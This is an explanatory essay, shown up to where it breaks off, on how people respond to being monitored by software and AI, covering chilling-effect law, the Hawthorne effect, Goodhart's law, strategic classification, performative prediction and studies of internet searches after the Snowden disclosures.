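# How people change their behaviour when AI watches them, and what that does to the measurements

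## What it means to be watched by AI

Algorithmic monitoring is the automated collection and analysis of what people do, say or produce, whether or not a human reads the result. Employers use it to rate work, insurers to set drivers' premiums, platforms to moderate posts and governments to look for threats. People who know or suspect they are monitored often change their behaviour. They may fall silent, take more care, learn what the software counts and do more of it, or move the activity elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the records, which describe how people act under observation and not necessarily how they act the rest of the time.

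In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. They told freelancers in one advertisement that an AI would assess their applications, and in the other that a human would. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Those who expected the AI rated themselves as more analytical, with an average of 4.41 compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. The gap is modest, and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on a live platform, but their controlled experiments found the same shift.

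A client who hires an event planner wants somebody who can run an event. That ability is the target outcome, meaning what the watcher cares about. The self-rating is the measured outcome, which is recorded as a stand-in for that ability. The announcement about who reads the applications changed the measured outcome but presumably not the target outcome, since it doesn't make anyone a better planner.

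### Five responses

| Response | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | Withholding something one would otherwise say, search for or publish | An employee deletes a complaint about pay before posting it in the company chat |
| Improvement | Raising the measured outcome by raising the target outcome | A driver whose insurer tracks braking leaves more room to the car ahead |
| Gaming | Improving the measured outcome without improving the target outcome | A home worker buys a device that jiggles the mouse so that the software logs activity |
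| Displacement | Moving a behaviour to a time, place or channel without monitoring | Colleagues take the complaint about pay to a private messaging group |
| Leaving the monitored setting | Giving up the job, service or place where the monitoring happens | The driver cancels the tracked policy and buys an ordinary one |

Two other terms overlap with these. Strategic adaptation means changing one's behaviour to get a better result from a system that scores or classifies people, and it includes both improvement and gaming. Preference falsification goes further than self-censorship. It means publicly expressing a view one does not hold, because expressing one's real view seems risky.

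The watcher sees a better score whether people improve or game the measure. The other responses in the table tend to leave nothing for the watcher to see. For example, an employer who finds no complaints in the company chat cannot tell whether the staff are content, cautious or complaining elsewhere.

### Where the ideas come from

The term "chilling effect" comes from American free-speech law, where courts first used it about vague and threatening rules. In the study of surveillance, it means that people give up lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences of being observed. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma loyalty oath for teachers and other public employees. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that such oaths have "an unmistakable tendency to chill that free play of the spirit" (quoted in Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect*). A 1965 case was closer to monitoring. The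 Post Office required people who wanted communist literature by mail to sign up for it, and the Court struck the rule down even though signing up carried no penalty. Middle Tennessee State University's *Chilling Effect* explains that the Court thought the rule would deter readers who were afraid to tell the government what they wanted.

The chilling-effect doctrine was harder to apply to surveillance itself. After the Detroit riots of 1967, the US Army built a system to collect information about political activity that might lead to disorder. Its agents attended public meetings, but most of the material came from the press, and the Army kept its reports in a computer data bank in Maryland. Activists sued, arguing that the system's mere existence inhibited them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court dismissed the suit by five votes to four: "Allegations of a subjective 'chill' are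 not an adequate substitute" for a specific harm or the threat of one. The majority reasoned that the government had regulated, forbidden or compelled something in the earlier cases, whereas these plaintiffs claimed to be chilled merely by knowing that the Army was collecting data.

Middle Tennessee State University reports that the decision also rested on the ground that the plaintiffs were obviously not chilled, since they had put their names to a lawsuit. The argument is harsh on the plaintiffs, but it points to a problem that exists outside court too, because the people surveillance has silenced most are the least likely to say so.

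The Court repeated its position in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), where lawyers and journalists could not show that the government had intercepted their calls, something the National Security Agency does not disclose. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, object that the majority missed the plaintiffs' complaint, which was that the threat of interception had already stopped them from holding conversations that the constitution protects. They find the word "chill" in about 13 per cent of the Court's free-speech cases, but no consistent test in any of them. In April 2026 the Court unanimously held that a subpoena for a nonprofit's donor records injured the organisation even before a court had enforced it. According to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, the Court reasoned that the subpoena's arrival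 would by itself deter donors. But a subpoena is a demand on a named organisation, the kind of compulsion that the *Laird* majority had accepted as a ground for suing, so the ruling does little to help people who merely know that an agency is gathering data.

In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed the panopticon, a prison with a ring of cells around a central tower. An inspector in the tower can see every inmate without being seen. He cannot watch everyone at once, but the inmates don't know when he is looking, so a prudent inmate behaves as if he is always being watched. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault took the design as a model of modern power. On his reading, the inmates come to police themselves, so discipline holds even when the tower is empty. This argument is about incentives and habit and has no measurements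 to support it. It also depends heavily on the inmates' uncertainty, because if they knew the inspector had left, they would have much less reason to behave.

Social scientists more often speak of the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that one is being studied. It is named after a Western Electric telephone-equipment factory near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the original data, which scholars had thought lost, in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The data did not show the pattern described in textbooks, in which output rose with every change in lighting, even when the lights were dimmed. The engineers always changed the lights on a Sunday, and output jumped on the Monday, but it jumped in the same way on Mondays when the lighting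 had not changed. Output was also 3 to 4 per cent higher while experiments were under way, but that difference disappeared once Levitt and List allowed for month-to-month changes within each room.

The Hawthorne effect may be real even though the legend behind it has not held up. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies that set out to measure it, all but one in the health sciences, and 12 of them found at least some statistically significant evidence. Pooling the studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17, where 1 would mean no effect. But the studies differed so much in what they did to people that the reviewers doubted whether there was a single effect to measure, and they would not say when it appears or how large it is.

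### What software changes

The most obvious difference between software and a human supervisor is how much each can watch. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Physicians watched for up to 15 minutes a day to see whether staff cleaned their hands when they should, while infrared cameras and sensors covered two rooms around the clock. In six months the physicians saw 484 occasions for hand hygiene. The electronic system logged 26,421 with no human observer present, even though the equipment often broke down and a camera ran continuously for only part of the period.

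The cost of judging what people produce has fallen just as steeply. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), 208 people each wrote captions for 20 pictures. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to grade the captions, for a total of $6,480. ChatGPT graded them for $11.67, plus a day of a researcher's time to write and run the program. At that price, an organisation has little reason to check only a sample of people's work.

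Records also last, and people find new uses for them. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that record the emergency treatment of children, points out that one recording may be used for documentation, debriefing, training, algorithm development and the hospital's quality statistics. The footage may stay in the hospital's systems long after the event, so a doctor on camera cannot know which people or systems will eventually assess the scene.

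The Army's data bank brought together scattered public information, and a lower court remarked that a good newspaper reporter could have gathered as much. Machine learning can go further and infer facts that appear nowhere in the information collected. Purchases, journeys and login times may together support a guess about illness, debt or a plan to resign, and a person who wants to keep such a fact private can hardly tell which information to withhold.

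This adds to a more general uncertainty about what the software scores. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games without being told who or what was assessing them. On average they suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was weak (0.12). Unlike employees, who can ask a manager what counts as good work, applicants who face unexplained software have to guess. The Upwork freelancers apparently guessed that an AI prefers analytical people.

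### Monitoring and the belief in it

People can be watched by software without knowing it, or think they are being watched when they are not. Secret monitoring changes nobody's behaviour until people find out about it, but a dummy camera can change behaviour from the day it goes up.

Most experiments vary who people believe will judge them. Researchers tell one group it will be an AI and another it will be a human, then compare what the groups do. This design isolates the effect of the announcement, which is often what an employer or a legislator wants to know. Researchers can learn much less from it about how people respond to a system that runs for years, penalises them, and gives them time to discover what it misses.

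In field studies it can be hard to establish what people believed. The physicians in São Paulo wore their uniforms and, if anyone asked, said they were looking for problems in the unit that needed correction. As far as the physicians knew, the staff never learned that the subject of the observation was hand hygiene. Yet the electronic system recorded 70.6 per cent compliance while a physician was observing and 40.3 per cent otherwise. Casaroto and colleagues attribute the difference to the Hawthorne effect. If the staff were unaware of the subject, part of the difference may have another cause, such as the mere presence of a senior colleague. But observers can rarely hide their purpose for long. In the interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, a hospital infection specialist described a nurse who would see the auditors arrive, walk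 into the room where her colleagues were and tell them to wash their hands.

### Telling improvement from its appearance

Suppose that a hospital's hygiene score rises after monitoring begins. Write M for the measured outcome, T for the target outcome on the same scale, and G for the gap between them, so that M = T + G. The change in the score is then

ΔM = ΔT + ΔG

and the record supplies only ΔM. A rise of ten points fits ten points of real improvement. It fits equally well with no improvement and a gap that has grown by ten. Nor does the gap require a single false entry. Staff who clean their hands in front of an auditor do clean them, and the mistake is to take those minutes for the whole day.

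To separate the two terms, researchers need a comparison: a control group without monitoring, a period without monitoring, or a record that does not depend on the watcher. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) describes a study that had all three, in one German intensive care unit. A student openly observed two rooms on ten mornings, while Wi-Fi dispensers counted every use of disinfectant, whether the student was there or not. By the student's count, staff followed the hygiene rules 70 per cent of the time. The dispensers logged 3.9 uses per patient per hour during those sessions, 2.6 in the same rooms on mornings without the student, and 3.1 in the neighbouring rooms while the student was next door. Use dropped back as soon as the session ended.

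The study's estimate of the true rate is about 53 per cent, which is 24 per cent below the observed figure. But its counts fell from 3.9 to 2.6, a drop of one third, which would put adherence near 47 per cent. Both estimates assume that staff had as many occasions to clean their hands on the days without the student. The score also seems to depend on who is observing, since a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit over the years.

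None of these comparisons is reliable by itself. In Germany, disinfectant use was higher in the neighbouring rooms than on the unobserved mornings, so the student's presence may have affected the control group too. A randomised trial fails in a similar way if the researchers watch both groups. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting influenza vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both arms. Because public health data pointed to a decrease, they began to suspect that the trial itself had changed behaviour, which comparing the arms could not have revealed.

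Periods without monitoring may differ from monitored periods in other ways. At Hawthorne, output fell when the experiments paused for the summer, but it also fell in rooms that had already left the experiment, so the drop is not clear evidence of a response to monitoring. Natural experiments, which estimate a cause's effect using an outside event instead of random assignment by the researcher, have the same problem, because the estimate also includes the effects of whatever else changed at the time of the event.

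An independent record is usually the strongest check, provided that people have not adapted to it as well and that it measures something close to the target outcome. The São Paulo dispensers could not count staff who washed with soap or used another dispenser, so a little of the apparent neglect may have been hygiene that the sensors missed. Lever presses are also only a proxy for the outcome hospitals want, which is fewer infections. Rahe and colleagues know of no convincing evidence so far that the newer monitoring technologies reduce infections.

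## Theories of how people respond to monitoring

Researchers who cannot see the target outcome need some idea of who will change their behaviour under monitoring, in which direction, and whether the change will last after the monitoring ends. Lawyers have developed much of the theory about people who fall silent when watched. Economists and computer scientists have worked mainly on people who carry on but shift their effort towards whatever the watcher records.

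### Why people fall silent

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave American lawyers their standard account of the chilling effect. A woman believes that what she wants to say is lawful. But statutes are vague, courts make mistakes, and defending a case costs money even if she wins, so she compares the value of speaking with the risk. Write B for the value of speaking, p for the chance of a prosecution or lawsuit, D for the cost of defending it, q for the chance that the court wrongly decides against her, and F for the penalty. She stays silent if

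p(D + qF) > B

The formula is an interpretation of Schauer's argument, though he did call the theory "at bottom, just a branch of decision theory". Under the formula, even a court that never errs can chill people, because D remains when q is zero. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), fearing that critics of officials would hold back lawful criticism if they had to guarantee every fact. Norton (2025) finds the same concern in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). In that case, the Court held that prosecutors in threat cases must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk of frightening the target, so a speaker who merely misjudges how her words will sound has less to fear.

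If Schauer is right, people should silence themselves mostly when their speech would be close to illegal, as with possible libel or threats. Those who know the risk and cannot afford a lawyer should go quiet first. A vague statute should have no effect if nobody has heard of it, and monitoring should matter only because it raises p, the probability of punishment.

Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that the evidence is against this account. He says most people know too little law to make the calculation, and he cites a review that found the effect of criminal sanctions to be "modest to negligible". His main counterexample is his own finding that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed the extent of American surveillance. No law forbade reading the articles, and Penney knew of no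 press reports of arrests for it. Neither argument is decisive. Deterrence research mostly studies offenders, whereas the speakers lawyers worry about include newspapers and campaign groups, which pay for legal advice. Wikipedia readers could also have feared being investigated by mistake without having heard of it happening to anyone.

In articles published in 2006 and 2007, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued that people also fear how information about them may be used or disclosed, which could lead to embarrassment, identity theft, blackmail or an entry on a watch list. He compared widespread surveillance to pollution because it can inhibit a whole society even when no single person can point to an injury. His account covers companies as well as governments, since a company can leak a customer's secrets even though it cannot prosecute her. It implies that people will stay silent about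 lawful subjects that are embarrassing or easy to misread, such as illness, debt or extremism, especially if exposure would hurt them. They should say even less about these subjects as records are kept longer and shared more widely, even if the law stays the same.

Penney objects that Solove still assumes that people weigh risks, which they do inconsistently when it comes to privacy. In many studies, people who say they value their privacy give it up for small rewards. Penney also cites experiments in which a picture of eyes makes people behave better, although they know that nobody is looking. Nobody collects any information in these experiments, so fear of a privacy harm cannot explain the result. But the result is disputed. Two meta-analyses found that such pictures do not make people more generous, while another found that they reduce antisocial behaviour.

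Penney (2025), in *Chilling Effects*, bases his own theory on conformity. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, illustrates it with a crowded bus stop, where passengers form a queue that no law requires and anyone who pushes in may get a scolding. People who are being watched are often unsure what the observer wants, and people who are unsure look to others for guidance. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a still point of light in a dark room, where it appears to move, and asked how far it had moved. People tested alone gave widely varying answers. When they answered aloud in groups of three, their answers converged, and they kept to the group's answer when he later tested them alone. Penney expects a person who wonders whether a remark will attract attention to conform in the same way, by saying what she thinks others would say in her place.

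On any subject where the group seems to agree, the people who stay silent should therefore be those who believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are in the minority. Some of them will also voice the accepted view, which is called preference falsification. In an online community where abuse is the norm, Penney expects conformity to make people more abusive.

| Account | What people respond to | Who falls silent first | On which subjects |
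|---|---|---|---|
| Legal fear | The risk of punishment and the cost of a defence | People who know the risk and cannot afford it | Those close to the legal line |
| Privacy harm | The risk of exposure or misuse of information | People whom exposure would hurt most | Lawful ones that are embarrassing or easy to misread |
| Conformity | Perceived social norms | People who think they are in a minority | Those on which the group seems to agree |

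Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, provide some evidence for choosing between the accounts. In online experiments in the United States in 2021 and 2023, they asked people for their views on gender and race and whether they were willing to publish them. Participants with progressive views were more willing. When participants knew that their answers might be published, they expressed less conservative views. American law protects both kinds of opinion, so legal fear explains little of this. Conformity explains it well if participants thought progressive views were the norm. But Solove's account can explain it too, because people may lose friends or a job over a published opinion. The two accounts are hard to separate, since a calculating person also has reason to avoid disapproval.

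Penney also claims to predict how strong a chill will be. His book names four causes: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and the power or authority of whoever is making the threat. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that knowing about mass surveillance affects people somewhat, and that having good reason to think their own group is a target affects them more. In an earlier study, he gave internet users several scenarios and found that a vague statute about online speech chilled them least, surveillance chilled them more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally chilled them most.

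Penney fitted a "chilling effects curve" to these results, but it is weak support for the theory. The curve is a quadratic fitted to three levels of personalisation, and a quadratic can fit any three averages exactly. Punishment is also most likely in the personal threat scenario, so Schauer's reasoning leads to the same ranking. Penney accepts that deterrence matters again when enforcement targets individuals.

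Conformity also depends on local norms, so Chen's mild complaint that the book relies heavily on American cases is more serious than it sounds. Unless researchers measure the norm separately, they can explain any silence in hindsight by supposing that a norm required it. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, argue that people under surveillance follow the perceived norms of their group without realising it. If so, a survey that asks people whether they censor themselves will miss part of the effect.

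In July 2026 Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier extended the argument to social change. According to Guillaud's *La surveillance ou le progrès social* (2026), they point out that gay relationships and recreational cannabis became acceptable only after a counterculture had defied the morality of its day. If AI surveillance can link every such act of defiance to a person's profile, fewer people will risk one, and the norm will be less likely to change. The FBI and East Germany also watched people, but Schneier and Penney reply that neither could cross-reference its material as AI can. On the conformity account, the process also reinforces itself, because people infer the norm from what others are willing to show, and monitoring has already changed what others will show.

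### Effort and what the employer can measure

Most employees have to keep working when they are monitored, and economists ask where their effort goes. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose an adviser in a call centre divides her day between answering calls, which software counts, and solving callers' problems, which nobody measures. She doesn't mind how she divides it, but working t hours lowers her wellbeing by (t − 6)²/2, through effort or boredom. On a fixed wage she therefore works six hours, and she gives three to each task because her manager asks her to.

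Now the employer adds a bonus of 1 for every hour she spends answering calls. Working on problems earns no bonus, so she stops doing it. She also lengthens her day until the burden of staying a little longer, t − 6, equals the bonus, which happens at seven hours. The software records seven hours of calls, up from three. If the value of her work to the employer is the product of the hours on each task, it has fallen from 9 to 0.

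The adviser will divide her time only if an extra hour earns her the same in both tasks, and the employer cannot pay for the one it cannot measure. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage may therefore be best, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results, which would reward drilling in basic skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. Another remedy is to split the work so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest.

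A bonus for the number of calls an adviser takes can lead her to solve fewer callers' problems if the two tasks compete for the same time. If solving one problem made the next call quicker, the bonus could improve both. An adviser who cares about her callers will also keep helping some of them without a bonus for it. The employer may be able to measure more of her work by having a language model grade whole conversations and assess whether the problem was solved, although she would then have reason to tailor her conversations to the model's grading. People can also reduce one kind of error while making more of another, as tennis umpires did once ball-tracking cameras could overrule them.

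The Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (1993) that monitoring can reduce effort even on the task the employer watches. Monitoring increases effort by making slacking riskier. But employees also take it as a sign that their employer distrusts them, and those who had worked hard out of loyalty may stop doing so. Frey expected this loss of effort, which he called crowding out, to outweigh the gain where employer and employee know each other personally, but not where the relationship is anonymous.

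The two theories differ on what happens after the bonus or the monitoring ends. If the employer withdraws the bonus, the adviser in the multitask model goes back to three hours on each task, but an employee who has lost her loyalty may not recover it when the employer removes the software. A study that covers only the monitored period cannot detect this difference. Frey's argument also has unclear implications for algorithmic monitoring. Software is impersonal, which should limit the insult, but it often replaces a manager who used to take people at their word.

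### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Others had described the problem before economists modelled it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. He was writing about central banks that had hoped to steer the economy through the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

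The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. His examples included school tests and the share of crimes that the police clear up, which detectives could raise by persuading a burglar to confess to other people's burglaries.

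Under Goodhart's law, the gap G in the equation M = T + G will change once people have a reason to raise the score M. Under Campbell's law, the target outcome T may also fall, as it does when a school stops teaching whatever is not in the test. Neither law predicts how large the effect will be, and neither holds where people respond by improving. Gaming becomes attractive when it takes less effort than raising the target outcome, so a more exact theory has to include the effort each response takes.

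### Strategic classification

Computer scientists put that cost at the centre of strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their features, at a cost, to change the decision. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two moves. An institution publishes a classifier f, which accepts or rejects people according to their features. A person with features x can then change them to x' at a cost c(x, x'). If acceptance is worth v to her and f rejects x, she moves to an x' that f accepts when

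v > c(x, x')

and she chooses the cheapest x' that will do. Otherwise she stays where she is. The institution should therefore choose f for the features that people will present, which may differ from the ones they have now. A person's true quality never changes in this model, so every move is gaming. One of the paper's illustrations is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. If admission depended on the number, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

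A hypothetical lender approves everyone who scores 50 or more. Of its 100 applicants, 50 are reliable and each scores 60. The other 50 are unreliable, with one at each score from 0 to 49. If nobody adapts, the lender makes no mistakes.

Now suppose a loan is worth 20 to an applicant and each extra point costs 1, perhaps in fees to a firm that tidies up credit files. Anyone with more than 30 points can reach the cutoff of 50 for less than the loan is worth. Twenty unreliable applicants do so, and the lender approves them along with the reliable ones. The lender can exclude them again by raising the cutoff to 70, because even the highest-scoring of them would have to spend more than 20 to reach it. But every reliable applicant must then spend 10 to get the same loan.

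| Bar | Unreliable applicants approved | Cost to each reliable applicant | Cost to all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 500 |

Raising the bar from 50 to 60 halves the number of bad loans and costs reliable applicants nothing. Above 60, each further point excludes one more unreliable person and costs the reliable applicants a total of 50. A lender that bears none of this cost has no reason to stop before 70. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) analyses this trade-off in general. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence described a similar waste, in which workers acquire education only to show employers that they are able.

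The burden can also exclude people the lender wants. If some reliable applicants must pay more than 2 for each point, the ten points cost them more than the loan is worth, and they give up. Because they never borrow, the lender's records can't show that they would have repaid.

All this assumes that applicants know the rule, which the Upwork freelancers did not, and that the lender knows how hard it is for applicants to adapt. Researchers in Kenya used a field experiment to estimate how hard it is for people to change their phone use.

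Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, show that adaptation also limits which patterns a classifier can use. Suppose the lender discovers that applicants with scores between 60 and 65 seldom repay, while those on either side usually do. If it rejects only that band, everyone in the band will raise their score to 65, which takes at most 5 points, and the rule will exclude nobody. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that a neural network, which can approximate almost any rule when the data stay fixed, loses this ability when people can respond.

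### Separating gaming from improvement

The lender's applicants could raise their scores only by buying points. Real applicants can also pay off their debts, which raises their scores and makes them better risks. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) allows for both. In its model, people divide a limited amount of effort among several activities, each of which affects the features that an evaluator can see.

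If an hour spent paying down debt adds one point to an applicant's score, and an hour spent moving balances between credit cards adds two, everybody who wants a better score will move balances. The lender can discourage this without identifying who does it. It can give less weight to the features that moving balances affects, until an hour of it adds less than a point and repayment becomes the better use of time.

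Changing the weights can favour repayment over moving balances only if the two activities affect the scored features differently. If moving balances improves every feature that repayment improves, and by at least as much per hour, no change of weights will make repayment the better choice. The lender then needs new information, such as income records. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if some rule that rewards better features can induce a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too, so more complicated rules offer no advantage here.

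The lender still has to know which activities make people more reliable. Having a savings account may predict repayment because careful people open one. If so, opening one to please the lender doesn't make a careless person more careful. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that designing a score which encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Past repayment records, however many there are, are rarely enough to establish this. The lender would need an experiment, or good independent reasons to believe that an activity makes people more reliable.

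### Predictions that change their own data

When people adapt to a model, they also change the data the institution uses to build its next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) describes this problem in a general form. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that results when the institution uses the model θ. This covers both gaming and cases where a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely.

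Write R(φ, θ) for the average error of a model φ on the data that people produce while θ is in use. Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining. They use θ for a while, collect new data, find the φ with the smallest R(φ, θ), put it into use and start again. The process can come to rest at a stable model, one for which

R(θ, θ) ≤ R(φ, θ) for every φ

No other model does better on the data that a stable model generates. The best model satisfies a different condition:

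R(θ, θ) ≤ R(φ, φ) for every φ

Here each candidate model is evaluated on the data that its own use would generate. Ordinary retraining never makes this comparison, because the organisation has data only from the models it has used.

The lender example illustrates the difference. Suppose 100 new applicants arrive each year with the same set of starting scores, and the lender retrains by choosing the bar that would have produced the fewest mistakes on last year's data, or the highest such bar if several tie. After a year with the bar at 50, the lender sees the reliable applicants at 60, twenty unreliable ones at exactly 50, and the rest at 30 or below. A bar of 60 would have produced no mistakes on these data, so the lender adopts it. Ten unreliable applicants in the next group then raise their scores to 60, which makes their scores identical to those of the reliable applicants. On the new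 data, a higher bar would turn away fifty reliable applicants to avoid ten unreliable ones, so the lender keeps the bar at 60 and makes ten bad loans every year.

A bar of 70 would have produced no errors. The lender cannot learn this from its records, because reliable applicants go to 70 only when the bar is there. The model at 60 is stable, although the one at 70 is best by the lender's count of errors. That count leaves out the 500 that reliable applicants would have to spend to reach 70, and they would much prefer a bar of 60.

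Retraining need not settle at all. If the lender chose the lowest whole-number bar with the fewest mistakes, it would creep up from 50 to 60 one point a year, drop to 40, return to 50 and begin again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. Under related conditions the stable and the best model also lie close together, and the distance between them shrinks with ε. So retraining is a reasonable policy where people respond weakly. The theorem does not cover the lender, whose count of mistakes jumps from one whole number to the next.

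Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways a model can reduce its prediction error. It can fit people's behaviour more closely (learning), or it can push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict (steering). An accuracy score alone is not enough to tell which has happened. If everyone under surveillance repeated the official opinion, a government could forecast their public statements almost perfectly and still not know how they would vote in a secret ballot.

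## Internet use before and after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The first stories revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Verizon customers and, under a programme called PRISM, obtaining data from nine American internet companies, including Google and Microsoft. Stories over the following months described the monitoring of emails, online chats and browsing histories. Because the monitoring stayed much the same that June while public knowledge of it changed suddenly, researchers could treat the disclosures as a natural experiment in what people do once they know somebody may be watching.

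Researchers had no control group because the news reached nearly everyone. Penney cites a 2014 survey in which 87 per cent of American adults had heard at least something about the surveillance programmes. Researchers therefore compared topics instead of people. If fear of the government stops people looking things up, they should read less about dirty bombs and about as much as before about bridges. The comparison works only if interest in both topics would otherwise have changed in the same way, and most objections to these studies concern that assumption.

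### Google searches

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2014) were the first to test whether the Snowden disclosures changed what people searched for, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. Marthews, who ran an advocacy group called Digital Fourth, expected to find an effect, while Tucker, an economist at MIT, expected to find none. They drew up 282 search terms, partly from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Independent raters judged whether searching for each term would get a person into trouble with the government, or with a friend, if it became known. Coders then downloaded weekly figures for 2013 from Google Trends, Google's public record of search interest, for the United States and its ten largest trading partners.

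In the United States, the Google Trends index for search terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by around 5 per cent after the disclosures. A fall in the index is not the same as a fall in the number of searches. In the other ten countries, people searched less for such terms, including "anthrax", and also for personally sensitive ones such as "eating disorder". The 5 per cent figure comes from a letter by Tucker, which Wittes (2014) published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* a month after the paper first appeared. Penney quotes the same figure from the paper's 2015 version.

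Google calculates the index from a term's share of all searches in a given place and week, and scales it so that the highest share in the period counts as 100:

index = 100 × (share this week) / (highest weekly share)

Suppose 1,000 out of a million searches in one week are for "anthrax", and some months later 1,020 out of 1.1 million are. The number of searches has risen by 2 per cent, but the index has fallen by 7 per cent because it measures the term's share of all searches. Marthews and Tucker used popular search terms as a rough control, which should reveal any general dilution. But Penney points out that without the raw counts, nobody can tell how many searches were lost. The index also doesn't distinguish between people's reasons for searching. Some people who google "anthrax" are looking for the thrash metal band, and Vice wondered whether these readers were still comfortable doing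 so.

Tucker wrote her letter in reply to *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA*, a post by Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security site Lawfare. Wittes had used Google Trends to gauge how much the public cared. Searches about the NSA rose sharply in June 2013 and soon fell. When he wrote, they stood at 19 on the scale of 100, about twice their level before the disclosures. Tucker answered that she too had suspected the public would be indifferent, but that the fall in sensitive searches was measurable. Both may be right, since people can avoid searching for words like "anthrax" without looking up the NSA.

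Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, raised a harder objection in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014). He accepted that American searches had changed by a small but definite amount, but he noticed a similar fall in the other categories of sensitive term. Either something else was the cause, he wrote, or "people are worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn". The abstract of the paper he was criticising describes the government-related terms as the main group affected in the United States, which answers part of his objection. It doesn't explain why people in other countries looked up fewer personal matters. They may have feared that an agency's files would leak, as Solove's account of privacy harm would suggest, but a change in Google's traffic unrelated to surveillance could produce the same pattern.

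### Wikipedia's articles on terrorism

Penney had better data, because Wikipedia provides unscaled view counts for each article. He took the keywords that the Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, found 48 matching articles in the English Wikipedia, and added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles received more than 81 million views over the whole period.

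To check whether readers might think these subjects risky, he asked 415 internet users to rate them from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about a subject, and 2.62 for how likely they were to avoid it if they knew that the government was monitoring people online. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale. Ratings varied widely between subjects on the official list. For avoidance, "Nigeria" averaged 2.07 and "improvised explosive device" averaged 3.46.

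Penney analysed the counts as an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. The equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃P + error

where Y is the number of views in month t, D is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, and P counts the months since. The coefficient β₁ is the monthly growth before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop at that point, and β₃ is the change in monthly growth from then on. A brief scare would appear in β₂ alone, whereas a chill that deepened over time would also make β₃ negative.

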